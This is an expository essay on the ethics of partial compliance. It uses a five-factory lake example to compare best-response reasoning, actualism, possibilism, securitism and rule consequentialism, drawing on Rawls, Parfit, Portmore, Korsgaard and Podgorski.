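# How to act when others will not do their part: one actor's influence and the collective outcome

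## The question, its terms and one example

In moral and political philosophy, the problem of partial compliance is how to act when others will not do their part. It arises when people, firms or states could bring about a good result together but some of them will not help. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the case of poor fishermen who feed their children from a shrinking stock. Whatever the others do, each man's children eat slightly better if he does not limit his catch. But if nobody limits his catch, all the children eat much worse than they would if everybody did. A fisherman who knows that the others will keep overfishing cannot bring about the better outcome, because he controls only one boat and limiting its catch will not save the stock.

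The ideal arrangement is the pattern of conduct that would be best if every actor followed it. Compliance is full when everyone follows it and partial when only some do. An actor's best response is the option with the best expected result, given what it expects the others to do. Under partial compliance, an actor's best response can differ from its part in the ideal arrangement, and the argument is over what the actor should do when that happens.

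### Why Rawls began with full compliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), he asked what principles would govern a perfectly just society, assuming that everyone in it acts justly and does his part in upholding its institutions. He called this strict compliance, which means the same as full compliance. The other part of his division, partial compliance theory, studies how to deal with injustice. It covers punishment, just war, compensation and the ways of opposing an unjust regime, from civil disobedience to militant resistance and revolution.

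Rawls granted that these are the urgent matters, the ones people face in everyday life. He still put full compliance first, partly because of how he derives his principles. He imagines people choosing the terms of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it, and he lets them rely on one another to keep to whatever they choose, so that they know their agreement is not in vain. But they also know the general facts of human psychology, and they are not allowed to agree to terms they know they could not keep, or could keep only with great difficulty.

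Rawls also thought that reformers need a picture of a just society. It gives them an aim and a rough measure of how far existing institutions fall short, so that they can start with the worst injustices. This view rests on his belief that only a theory of the just society provides a systematic grasp of the more pressing problems. He acknowledged that he was assuming this and did not try to prove it.

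May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, asks why the norms for responding to real injustice should depend on a picture of a world where everyone complies, when nobody should argue for a tax code or a speed limit on that premise. The standard reply is that we have to know what we are aiming for before we can decide how to get there. May replies instead that people who take part in a cooperative scheme are answerable to each other, and each has the standing to demand that the others keep to its rules. To know what they may demand, one has to work out what the rules would ask of each person if everybody followed them. Somebody's failure counts as a failure only against that standard.

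May's reply has an advantage for people who doubt that the ideal will ever come about, because they still need the ideal to judge who has defaulted and by how much. But neither reply covers what those who have not defaulted should do next.

Rawls noted that his imagined choosers did not have unjust conditions in mind when they settled on their principles, so the principles might not hold under such conditions. When he discusses public goods (goods such as national defence, which everyone enjoys in the same amount whether or not they have paid), he makes the duty to contribute depend on what we expect others to do. A sense of justice, he writes, leads us to do our share "when we believe that others, or sufficiently many of them, will do theirs". He thought that in a large society only an enforced rule can normally give people that confidence. An income tax that relied on goodwill would be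 unstable even under reasonably ideal conditions, because each taxpayer would suspect the others of finding excuses. This suggests that the problem of partial compliance is worst where nobody can enforce the arrangement, as between states or between rival firms with no common regulator.

"Ideal theory" has since come to mean several things. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. non-ideal theory*, separates three contrasts: full against partial compliance, utopian against realistic theory, and theories of an end state against theories of the transition to it. How to act when others will not do their part is a question about compliance, though it also concerns transition when an actor asks whether its own step will bring the ideal nearer. Within nonideal theory, Rawls also distinguished adjusting to natural limits or historical accident from responding to injustice. A neighbour who cannot pay his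 share of a new roof leaves the same shortfall as one who refuses to pay, but the two hardly deserve the same response.

### Five factories and a lake

In one example, five factories discharge waste into a lake. The lake recovers only if all five install filters, and its recovery is worth 30. Each filter costs 3. A factory can instead spend the 3 on water treatment, which yields 4 whatever the other factories do, or it can do nothing, at no cost and with no gain. Gains and costs count equally whoever receives or pays them, so a factory deciding what to do asks what is best for everyone together rather than for itself.

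If all five filter, the total is 30 less 15 in costs, which is 15. If all five treat, each produces a surplus of 1 and the total is 5. If one factory filters and the rest do nothing, its 3 is simply gone. The cases in between matter as well:

| Factories that filter | Total if the rest treat water | Total if the rest do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 |
| 3 | −7 | −9 |
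| 4 | −11 | −12 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |

The best outcome is for all five to filter, but if four filter and one refuses, the group is worse off than under any other combination. Each filter up to the fourth lowers the total, and the fifth raises it by 26 or 27. This is related to the theorem of the second best in economics, which holds that when one condition of an ideal can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be the best course. Treating water always beats doing nothing by exactly 1, so doing nothing is never the best response and serves mainly as a baseline.

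The table illustrates two more terms. The difference made by an act is the gap between the outcome if the actor does it and the outcome otherwise. If four factories have filters and the fifth would otherwise do nothing, the fifth filter makes a difference of 27. An act is pivotal if a threshold would not have been reached without it, as with that fifth filter. If a factory's neighbours are all treating water, its filter is not pivotal and makes a difference of −4 compared with joining them.

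The factories would face this problem even if none of them were selfish. Parfit's fishermen are torn between their own children and everyone's children, because each does better by his own if he overfishes, whatever the rest do. The factories have no such conflict. If all five are filtering, no factory can improve the total by changing course alone, and the same is true if all five are treating. Even a perfectly public-spirited factory cannot tell from the table alone which to choose, and has to know, or guess, what the other four will do.

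Rawls calls the two kinds of trouble isolation problems and assurance problems, terms he took from the economist Amartya Sen. In an isolation problem, people who decide separately end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached, although each decided rationally given what the others were doing. Rawls describes it as the general case of the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, each person is willing to contribute if the others do, but they lack confidence that the others will. Five public-spirited factories would face an assurance problem. If one of them has made it plain that it will not filter, the other four cannot get that assurance, and they face partial compliance.

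The example deserves some suspicion because its threshold is all or nothing, whereas in many real lakes three filters out of five would do some good. In cases like that of the fishermen, Parfit allows for a softer threshold: the smallest number of contributors at which their children do better than if nobody had contributed. That number may be well short of everyone, but in the lake it is all five. An argument that depends on the first four filters being useless will not carry over to cases in which every contribution helps a little.

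### What to do, how much to bear, how to judge

People who argue about partial compliance often have different questions in mind, such as what the actor should do, how much it has to bear, and, afterwards, how the actor or somebody else should judge its part in the result.

Suppose that the fifth factory on the lake refuses to pay for a filter but will let the others fit one to its outflow. If the other four pay 3.75 each instead of 3, the total is still 15 and the lake recovers. If only the result matters, the four should pay. Yet someone could accept these figures and still deny that the four owe the extra 0.75 each. The part of a shared task that defaulters leave undone is called the slack. Whether compliant actors must take it up depends on what a fair share is and whether other people's defaults can enlarge it.

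Suppose that all five promised to filter, but one did not and didn't tell the others. The other four have spent 12 and the lake is still dirty. They may have acted well given what they knew, but the result is the worst in the table. Are they responsible for the wasted 12, or is the fifth factory? Credit for success is about as hard to divide. If the lake recovers, each of the five can truthfully say that the whole gain of 30 would have been lost without its filter, and those five claims add up to 150.

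Parfit divides a moral theory in a similar way. One part describes what all the members of a group should ideally do, assuming they all try and succeed. Another describes what each of them ought to do, given that people are often unsure of the effects of their acts and that some will act wrongly. Two more parts deal with the motives people should have, and a fifth covers blame and remorse, because these can change what people do later. Like Rawls, Parfit would first settle what everyone should ideally do, since that determines the ultimate aims the other parts serve. He does not infer that each person should act as if everyone else were complying. He thinks a fisherman, for example, should restrict his catch provided that enough others do so too.

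### When the actor is an organisation

So far we have treated a factory as if it were a person with one mind. A person's aims can shift too. Parfit describes someone who always does what best serves his aims at that moment, but who over time achieves less of what he wants at each moment. He admits that he is like this about tidiness. He never spends energy on being tidy, and the mess keeps getting in his way.

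The difficulty is greater for an organisation because its future conduct depends partly on other people. The director who approves a filter this year may be gone in three, and her successor may have other priorities or answer to other owners. If the filter becomes worthwhile only after years of upkeep, the present director has to predict what her own factory will do later, much as she predicts what the other four will do. A plan that is best if the organisation sticks to it may be a poor one if it probably won't. If the factory runs the filter for twelve months and then shuts it off, the loss could be as great as if a neighbour had refused to filter.

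This affects promises as well. Rawls's imagined choosers may not enter agreements that they know they cannot keep, and a director who makes promises on behalf of people she has not met should take that rule seriously. But she has tools that a private person lacks. A contract or a change to the company's charter can bind her successors to the plan more firmly than a resolution binds the person who made it. How firmly depends on who can undo the contract or change, so the other factories have good reason to ask who that is before they spend their own 3.

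### Four answers

Moral philosophers have given four main answers to an actor in this position. The first is that it should choose its best response, which is whatever will bring about the most good given how the others will in fact behave. The second is that it should do its part in the ideal arrangement, whether or not the others do theirs. The third is that it should find out who else is willing to cooperate and do its part in the best plan they can carry out together. The fourth is that it should do the share it would have if everyone complied, and that it is not obliged to do more when others fail to do their part.

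## Doing what is best given what others will do

An actor that chooses its best response predicts what others will do and plans around it, as a farmer does with the weather. A farmer who expects a dry spring does not sow the crop that would do best in a wet one, and people do not blame him for that choice.

The case for treating people in the same way begins with the fact that what an act achieves often depends on what others are doing. Douglas Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, gives the example of a submarine commander who can launch a missile by turning his key only if his executive officer turns another key at the same time. If the officer is not going to turn his key and the commander cannot change that, the commander cannot launch the missile, whatever his orders are. A factory whose neighbours won't filter is in the same position. Their refusal may be blameworthy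 in a way that a drought is not, but blaming them does not make the lake cleaner. If the factory filters anyway, other people lose too, because it could have spent the same 3 on treating water for them to drink. They could fairly ask why they should go without that water so that the factory can do what would have been its part if its neighbours had filtered too.

### How sure a factory has to be

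Suppose a factory thinks that each of the other four will filter with probability p, independently. If it treats water, it produces a guaranteed surplus of 1. If it installs a filter, it spends 3, and the lake yields 30 only if all four others filter too, which has probability p⁴. The expected surplus from the filter is then 30p⁴ − 3. The other factories' own spending and production are the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison. Filtering is the best response when 30p⁴ − 3 is greater than 1, which happens when p is above about 0.60.

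| Chance that each neighbour filters | Chance that all four do | Expected gain from filtering rather than treating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | −2.1 |
| 0.6 | 13% | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 15.7 |

At the threshold, the chance that the lake will recover is only 4 in 30, or about 13%. So a factory can think its filter will probably be wasted and still be right to install it, because the lake is worth so much more than the filter. To justify giving up, the factory has to say how unlikely it is that the others will all install filters and how much is at stake, not just that they probably won't.

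The figure of 0.60 depends on the neighbours deciding independently. If all four follow the same trade association's advice, so that either all of them filter or none does, the factory should filter as long as p is above 0.13. But if three neighbours are certain to filter and the fourth is certain not to, filtering leaves the factory 4 worse off than treatment, even though the neighbours are 75% reliable on average. The factory therefore needs to know how its neighbours' decisions are connected and, above all, how reliable the least reliable neighbour is.

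Even if every factory chooses its best response, all five can get stuck treating water. Unlike the weather, people may react to what an actor does, so an actor looking for its best response has to count those reactions among the effects of its act.

### What may be held fixed

An accurate forecast can still be a bad reason for acting if it concerns something the actor could change just by deciding differently. Portmore proposes that when we ask whether someone ought to do one thing, we should not take it as fixed that she will do another if she now has as much control over the second as over the first.

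Portmore's main example is a doctor, Singh, who can cure a patient's painful condition by injecting drug A with her right hand and drug B with her left. Either drug alone will kill him. If he gets neither, he will live, but he will stay in pain and can never be cured. The patient has jilted Singh, and she is going to kill him by giving him only A. If we take it as given that she won't give him B, then she ought not to give him A, since A alone is fatal. Portmore thinks this reasoning is bad, because whether she gives B is just as much up to her as whether she gives A. She ought to cure the patient, and she can't do that without giving him A, so she ought to give him A.

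If instead a colleague is holding B and won't use it, whatever Singh says or does, Singh ought to keep A in the syringe. The drugs work as before, but she no longer controls the second injection. This difference in control justifies an actor in taking other people's conduct as given.

Doing what is best given what others will do doesn't justify taking all of their conduct as given. Portmore imagines a criminal, Katia, who is going to kill a policeman for his gun. The policeman's brother will then come after her, and she will need a gun to defend herself. She can't cite the brother's pursuit as a reason for the killing, since he will pursue her only because of it. A factory would make the same mistake if it defended ordering treatment equipment by saying that its neighbours were going to abandon the lake, when they were going to do so because they had seen it place the order.

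An actor may also have to take some of its own future conduct as given. Someone who knows that he will drink too much tonight, whatever he resolves this afternoon, should arrange a lift home. Portmore accepts this reasoning even though the drinking will be voluntary, because nothing the man can do or intend now will keep him sober.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about how much an agent may hold fixed in this way about their own future. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), following an earlier case of Holly Smith's. A journal invites the professor to review a book, and the question is whether he should accept. He is the best person for the job, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it,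 which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the journal will find someone else who will do a decent job.

Actualists think he should decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines actualism, roughly, as the view that an agent ought to do something if and only if she can do it and the outcome would be better than if she did anything else open to her at the time. Possibilists think he should accept. On their view, an agent ought to do something if and only if she can do it and it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Both sides agree that the professor can accept and then write the review, but they disagree about whether the fact that he won't write it affects what he ought to do now.

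The dispute between possibilists and actualists is about the agent's own future acts. Possibilists compare the series of acts that this particular agent can perform, so they don't want everyone to act as though the whole world will cooperate. Timmerman and Zakhem (2020) point out in *Sweatshops and Free Action* that possibilists regard an agent's future self as importantly different from other agents, whom she doesn't control. If four factories are going to treat water whatever the fifth does, a possibilist and an actualist will both tell the fifth to treat water too, because nothing it can do, now or later, would make a lone filter useful. Someone who thinks the fifth factory should filter anyway needs an argument other than possibilism.

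The two views conflict when the factory's own later conduct is in question. Suppose the other four have installed filters and will keep them running. If the fifth installs a filter and maintains it, the total is 15. If it treats water, the total is −11. If it installs a filter and lets it break down before the lake recovers, the total is −15. If the managers would in fact let the filter break down, an actualist would tell them to treat water, while a possibilist would tell them to install the filter, since they could maintain it.

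In practice the managers will rarely be certain what they themselves will do, but they can estimate the probability, as they do for their neighbours. If the other four filters are assured, installing the fifth is the better choice if the managers are more than 13% likely to maintain it.

### Joining now and reforming later

A firm with a chance to enter a harmful trade may argue that the trade will go on without it, and that it will behave better than the others and help clean the trade up. It would be best if the firm joined and did this, second best if it stayed out, and worst if it joined and behaved like everyone else. The professor's three outcomes were ranked the same way. On a possibilist view, the firm should join if it could carry out the reforms, even if everyone who knows the firm can see that it won't. On an actualist view, whether it should join depends on what it would do after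 joining.

The firm's argument contains two predictions. The first is that other people will carry on the trade regardless, which a possibilist can accept as readily as an actualist if it is true. The second is about what the firm itself will do. If the firm expects its rivals to behave badly because they have always put profit first, it should also judge itself by what it did the last time its profits and principles conflicted, rather than by its intentions.

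Timmerman and Zakhem apply the dispute to a factory owner, Eddie, who is about to start making T-shirts in a poor country. It would be best if he paid a high wage and kept the factory open for as long as it made a profit. But Eddie dislikes giving up profit, so if he starts with a high wage, he will close the factory in frustration after six months, even though it is still profitable. That is the worst outcome, since by then his workers have taken on commitments they can't meet. If he starts with a low wage, he will keep the factory open, which is better than closing it but worse than keeping it open on a high wage. Actualism implies that Eddie ought to pay the low wage, and possibilism that he ought to pay the high one.

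Timmerman and Zakhem find both ways of thinking in the existing literature on sweatshops, though the writers rarely state them. Critics of sweatshops tend to argue from what employers could pay, while defenders tend to argue that the workers would be worse off without the job. But some defenders mean that a firm which raises wages will lose business to its rivals and have to cut jobs. A possibilist can accept that too, because Eddie doesn't control his rivals. They acknowledge that not every such argument has the structure of Eddie's case. The distinction matters because Eddie would be choosing to close if he did it out of annoyance, but not if the market forced him to.

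Conduct that one person must take as given may be another person's choice. Some writers hold that consumers may buy sweatshop goods even though employers are wrong to produce them that way, because a shopper can't ensure that the workers get a decent wage and the employer can. This is plausible, but *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Dangers of Theoretical Oversimplification* points out that the case for leaving sweatshops alone assumes there is no legitimate way to persuade employers to pay more. If there is one, the shopper too may be treating low wages as fixed when she could help to raise them.

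### Getting off the hook, and walking into disaster

The usual complaint about actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own vices. Timmerman and Zakhem imagine that Eddie could save many lives by improving working conditions, at a cost of pennies a month. But if he agreed to do so, he would raise everyone's hopes, then get angry about the money and cancel the improvements. Actualism implies that he has no duty to agree. The factory that would let its filter break down is in a similar position. Its carelessness excuses it from an act that could have improved the total by 26, because the act would actually lead to a further loss of 4. In a more extreme version, Eddie will murder two employees tomorrow unless he murders one tonight. An actualist has to say that he ought to murder one tonight, although he is able to murder nobody.

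Jackson and Pargetter replied that the professor ought to decline if we compare only accepting with declining, but ought to accept and write the review if we compare whole courses of action. He can't do both, yet he can still do everything he ought to do, as they explain in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he wouldn't write it, so he would have had no duty to decline. He is therefore not excused, because he is failing in a duty he could have met.

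This reply implies that the professor ought to accept and write, but that it isn't true that he ought to accept. Portmore finds this hard to believe. If a man ought to write a cheque and then post it, he ought to write it. The reply also has a practical drawback, because it gives two answers to a director who asks whether to sign a contract. She gets one if she compares signing with not signing, and another if she compares the company's possible courses over the next ten years, and she still has to decide whether to sign.

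Possibilists have the opposite problem, because following their advice can lead to disaster. Suppose Eddie's workers are desperately poor, and he would keep the factory open if he paid them one cent less than a decent wage. If he pays the full wage, he will close it and leave them destitute. Possibilism implies that he ought to pay the extra cent.

Possibilists answer by distinguishing two kinds of duty. Eddie has an unconditional duty to pay the full wage and stay open. Given that he won't stay open if he pays it, he may also have a conditional duty to pay the slightly lower wage. Possibilists treat advice in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Fred Feldman, a possibilist, who compares giving advice to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. So the professor's friend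 should tell him that he ought to decline the invitation, even though, on Feldman's view, that claim is false.

This reply works, but it concedes a lot. If Eddie knows himself well and asks what he should actually do, the conditional duty gives him the same answer as actualism, and the two views disagree only about whether he is doing wrong. Timmerman and Zakhem accept this division openly and call their view hybridism. They think Eddie has a moral duty to pay the high wage and keep the factory open, and that we can blame him for failing to do so. But in a second, practical sense, he ought to pay the low wage, because it is the least bad thing now under his control. This view seems about right for a firm that stays out of a bad trade because it can't trust itself to behave well, since the firm has chosen sensibly but has nothing to be proud of.

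### What the actor can secure now

Securitists try to avoid both problems by narrowing the options. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Probabilism* that a course of action is securable for someone at a given time if she can form an intention at that time that would lead her to carry it out. Securitists hold that she should take the best course she can secure now. They treat anything in her own future that she can't secure now as given, just like other people's conduct.

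Portmore's Professor Malice has also been invited to review a book, but he hates the author and is going to decide to accept and write an unfair review. Accepting and writing a fair review is worth 100, declining is worth 75, and accepting and writing an unfair one is worth −100. Unlike Procrastinate, Malice always carries out his intentions. A securitist will therefore tell Malice to accept and write a fair review, since he would write one if he decided to now, but will tell Procrastinate to decline, since no decision he makes now will get the review written.

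Securitism also rules out the excuse that the actor would otherwise have done something worse. Timmerman and Zakhem discuss a man in a boat who offers to save a drowning swimmer for $10,000 and would otherwise let him drown. They say that actualism obliges the man to demand the money. This seems to hold only if we compare demanding the money with whatever he would do instead. If he can decide on the spot to save the swimmer for nothing, and would follow through, then a free rescue is one of the options he can secure, and it is plainly better. Their own definition of actualism, which covers everything under the agent's present control, gives the same result. The same reasoning applies to a firm that defends a harmful product by saying that it would otherwise have sold a more harmful one.

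Critics reply that securitism is still too lenient. If no resolution Eddie could make tonight would stop him from killing two people tomorrow, a securitist seems committed to saying that he ought to kill one person tonight to prevent this. Securitists can reply that we would take tomorrow's murders as given if somebody else were going to commit them, and that Eddie has no more control tonight over what he will do tomorrow than over what a stranger will do. This comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because many people would also refuse to kill one person to stop a stranger from killing two. But the objection is then partly to killing as a means, and it would apply to any view that counts only results.

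For organisations, the securitist test has the advantage of not depending on who will be in charge later. In another of Portmore's examples, the professor who accepts the invitation goes through something like teleportation before the book arrives, and it is unclear whether the same person comes out. A traditional possibilist has to settle that question before saying whether the first professor should accept. Portmore thinks the answer can't matter, and that the first professor's decision turns on whether he or she can get the second one to write the review. Similarly, the directors of a company need to know whether anything they can do today will make their successors keep the promise, and they can work that out without a theory of whether it will be the same company under new owners.

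Actors may also have a duty to bind themselves in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an apathetic man who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but will do so only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy, which bores him. On a possibilist view, he may play video games instead, since he could still give the money away tomorrow. An actualist would tell him to read. A firm that joins a bad trade relying only on its good intentions is like the man who plays video games. If only a contract or a change to its charter would make it keep to its reforms, it should put that in place before it joins. If nothing it can do would make it keep to them, it should stay out.

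## Doing one's part in the arrangement that would be best for all

An actor that always chooses its best response lets other people's failures shape what it does. Some moral philosophers think it should instead follow principles that everyone could will, or that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. At the lake, the obvious principle is that every factory installs a filter. In the simplest version of the view, a factory should install its filter even if it expects its four neighbours to treat water.

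### Principles for everyone

Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on a maxim (a principle stating what we are doing and why) that we could also will to be a universal law. His example is a man who gets money by making a promise to repay it that he doesn't intend to keep. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes Kant to be asking the practical question of whether everyone could use this kind of act to achieve this purpose. If everyone made false promises to get money, nobody would believe them or hand over any money, so the man's plan works only because most people don't do the same.

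Rule consequentialists compare results instead. In *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, Portmore (2015) defines their view as the claim that an act is permissible if and only if, and because, the ideal code of rules permits it. The ideal code is the one whose adoption has the highest expected value. Adopting a code can mean complying with it, which is doing what it requires, or accepting it, which is more like having it as one's conscience and doesn't guarantee compliance. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is a leading modern defence of the acceptance version.

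The two traditions may be closer than they look. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) claims that Kant's formula needs two revisions, and that it then succeeds only because it supports rule consequentialism. Whether or not he is right, both traditions begin by imagining a world in which people in general act on a principle, and must explain how that world is relevant to an actor who doesn't live in it.

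### Exceptions and expectations

This approach is appealing partly because it lets nobody make an exception of himself. According to Korsgaard, someone who acts on a maxim that others in his circumstances could not also act on treats his own reason as stronger than their exactly similar reasons. For example, a fisherman who overfishes to feed his hungry children while the others hold back depends on their restraint for his extra catch, even though their children are hungry too.

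It is harder to accuse a fisherman of making an exception of himself if he overfishes because everyone else already does. Everyone in his position could do the same, and each would still catch a little more than if he held back. A factory that treats water because its four neighbours do isn't making an exception of itself either. The charge is a good one against people who exploit the restraint of others, but it doesn't show that anyone should keep holding back when nobody else does.

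Perl's *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021) offers another argument, based on predictability. It uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a small-town sheriff who has no idea who committed a murder, but knows that a mob will hang five people unless he pins it on someone. If he can get away with framing one person, four more people will survive, yet most of us think he must not do it. Rule consequentialists can explain this by appealing to the value of people's trust in the courts, which leads them to take their disputes there. That trust depends on how officials in general behave, and one sheriff can't destroy or restore it. If its value counts against framing an innocent person, the sheriff has to consider more than the effects of his own act.

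Someone who favours best responses could reply that a sheriff can rarely be sure of getting away with framing someone, so he would do best to adopt a policy of never doing it. Perl answers that a policy with an exception for high stakes and a low risk of discovery might do better still, so the reply shows only that framing is usually wrong. Perl's answer seems right, but in Thomson's case most other officials are doing their part, and there is trust to protect. If every other sheriff in the state routinely framed suspects, the value of trusted courts would be a much weaker reason for this one to let five people hang. He might have other reasons not to frame someone, such as the injustice to that person, but those don't come from the benefits of a general practice.

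### Unconditional pacifism

Parfit's ideal world objection, from *On What Matters* (2011), concerns the rule never to use violence. If everyone followed it, there would be no violence, so it is among the best rules for everyone to follow. The simplest form of rule consequentialism holds that any act that accords with such a rule is right. It therefore implies that it is right to stand by while an attacker kills people, even if we could easily stop him by force. But the rule ranks among the best because of its results in a world without attackers, where nobody needs defending.

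Parfit makes the same complaint about Kant's formula. *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (Perl, 2023) quotes his objection that the formula requires certain acts even when other people aren't acting in the same way and the acts therefore "would make things go very badly, and for no good reason".

The lake case has the same structure. "Always install a filter" is the best rule if all five factories follow it, but it does the most damage if four follow it and one refuses.

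Ranking rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them, rather than complied with them, still favors pacifism, because there would be very little violence if everyone accepted it and it is a simple rule. A rule consequentialist who insists that pacifism is right anyway has to explain why anyone should care. Portmore argues that we don't always have sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires. If so, either the theory is false or we sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what morality requires.

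### Lying to the murderer at the door

In Kant's most notorious example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Kant says that we must not lie. He adds that if we say the victim is out, and the victim has slipped out without our knowing and the murderer meets him in the street, we may be to blame for his death.

Korsgaard tries to keep the ideal behind this without accepting the conclusion. She argues that the lie passes Kant's universal law test. Even if everyone lied to murderers at the door, the lie would still work, because a murderer who asks questions assumes that people don't know he is a murderer. But another of Kant's formulas, which requires us always to treat people as ends and never merely as means, rules out every lie, because nobody can agree to being deceived. Anyone who knew enough to agree would not be deceived.

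Her solution is a two-level theory, modelled on Rawls's division between ideal and nonideal theory. In ordinary life we should live up to the stricter formula. When we are dealing with evil, and living up to that formula would make us a tool of evil, the formula becomes a goal to work towards, while the universal law test still sets a minimum that nobody may go below. She finds a precedent in Kant's writing on war. He wanted lasting peace, but he didn't think a nation had to practise simple pacifism and become easy prey. It could fight, under rules that kept peace as the long-term aim.

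This is more attractive than a rule that we may abandon our principles when the consequences are "very bad", which leaves unclear how bad they have to be. Korsgaard also worries that if very bad consequences are enough, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones aren't. But her own exception is narrow. Her argument from the universal law test depends on the murderer's deception. If he announces what he wants, she thinks we may refuse to answer but not lie, unless he forces an answer out of us. She also admits that the argument would permit lying to a philanthropist who poses as a pollster to find people who deserve his money, since he is a deceiver too. But she thinks we have no good reason to lie to him and would do better to tell him we know what he is up to.

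It is unclear whether the exception covers the lake, because a factory that openly refuses to filter isn't deceiving anyone, and a neighbour who wastes 3 on a useless filter is hardly a tool of evil. If it does, the advice to treat water for now and work towards conditions in which all five could filter is sensible. The universal law test can't settle the matter by itself, since all five factories could follow either policy.

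### Rules with a clause for defaulters

The obvious fix is to include in the rule what to do when other people don't follow it. Instead of "never use violence", the rule could be "never use violence unless somebody else uses it first, in which case defend yourself and others", which is much closer to what most people believe.

Unfortunately, the two rules tie if we rank rules by the results of everyone complying with them. When everyone complies, nobody uses violence first, so the extra clause never applies and can't improve the results. Parfit pointed out that this is true of any other clause, including "in which case kill as many people as you can". At the lake, "filter, but if anyone refuses, treat water" ties with "filter, but if anyone refuses, poison the lake".

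Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018), considers three ways of breaking the tie. We could do only what all the tied rules require, but once somebody has been violent, the rules have no requirement in common. We could follow Hooker and choose the rule closest to conventional morality, but in a society with a bloodthirsty morality, that rule might require killing. Or we could choose whichever tied rule would have the best results in the actual situation. But then, whenever somebody fails to do their part, we should do whatever is best given what others are doing, so rule consequentialism has the same practical implications as the view it was meant to replace.

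Clauses about what others do have another problem at the lake. Suppose all five factories accept the rule "filter if the other four will, and otherwise treat water". Everyone complies if all five filter, but everyone also complies if all five treat water, which is much worse. The rule is good for a single factory that knows what its neighbours will do, but we can't say how good it would be for everyone to follow it until we know which outcome would result.

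### Ninety per cent, and other rates

Rule consequentialists have mostly tried to solve the problem by ranking rules at acceptance rates below 100%, and Hooker recommends 90%. The remaining 10% provide the attackers whom the simple version left out, so a rule about self-defence can now do some good, and a clause that requires a massacre will do badly. This breaks the ties and deals with pacifism well enough.

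The lake case is harder. Suppose there are many such lakes, and each factory independently accepts a given rule with the same probability. Factories that reject the rule do nothing. The average total per lake is then as follows.

| Share of factories that accept the rule | "Always filter" | "Always treat water" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| 91% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
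| 80% | −2.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% | −6.6 | 2.5 |

Treating water is slightly better at Hooker's rate of 90%, but filtering is better at 91%. A factory's duty seems unlikely to depend on which of these figures a philosopher picks, and Podgorski notes that critics have called the choice of rate arbitrary.

The result also depends on which people reject the rule. Podgorski gives the example of a rule that the wealthiest 10% should donate half their income. If 90% of people accept it, the result depends greatly on whether the other 10% are the richest or the poorest. Similarly, if the factories that reject the filter rule are all at the same lakes, 90% of lakes recover, and filtering beats treatment by 13.5 to 4.5.

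Either way, the factory's instruction does not depend on what its neighbours actually do. If the 90% test favours filtering, the factory should filter even when all four neighbours have refused. If the test favours treatment, it should treat water even when the other four have installed filters and one more would save the lake.

In 2006, Michael Ridge proposed averaging over all rates of acceptance. This avoids picking a single rate, but we still have to decide how much weight each rate gets. If they all count equally and the refusals are scattered at random, the filter rule averages −2.5 and the treatment rule 2.5. On this view, the factory whose four neighbours have already filtered should treat water, because filtering would have gone badly at rates of acceptance that don't apply to its lake. Averaging makes the theory too pessimistic in this case.

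Parfit's own solution was to look for rules that do best at every rate. Neither of these rules does, since filtering is better above about 90.4% and treatment is better below it. Holly Smith discussed a proposal to judge each rule at the rate that suits it best, but did not ultimately endorse it. That rate is 100% for both rules, and filtering is better at 100%, so the proposal again selects "always filter".

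### Landmines

Podgorski thinks the problem comes from imagining any world that the actor can't bring about by itself, whether that world is better or worse than ours. In his view, these repairs fail because they are based on the assumption that it comes from imagining worlds that are too good.

To show this, he invents "utility landmines", devices that do nothing until triggered. A triggered goodmine produces unlimited good things forever, and a triggered badmine destroys the universe. Suppose a goodmine will go off only if everyone follows the rule "do a jumping jack at noon every day", and a badmine will go off if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others aren't following the rule. In fact, not everyone follows it. The simplest rule consequentialism still permits us to do a jumping jack and destroy the universe, because following the rule would be wonderful if everyone did.

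Hooker's version has the same problem if the goodmine responds to 90% acceptance instead. Ridge's version has it too if the goodmine goes off whenever acceptance is above 80% and actual acceptance is lower, because the enormous benefits at the higher rates then dominate the average.

Hooker's reply to cases like this is that the ideal code would include a rule to avoid disaster. But Podgorski can adjust the example so that the goodmine goes off only if people accept a rule with no such exception. The code without the exception then has better results in the imagined world, so we should still do the jumping jack in ours.

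He also describes "duds", mines that nothing we do could trigger and that no one else has the burden of triggering or avoiding. If we learn of a dud, it would be bizarre to change our plans because of what it would have done in some other world. Yet a dud can change which rule has the best results in an imagined world, and so, according to rule consequentialists, it can change what we ought to do in this one.

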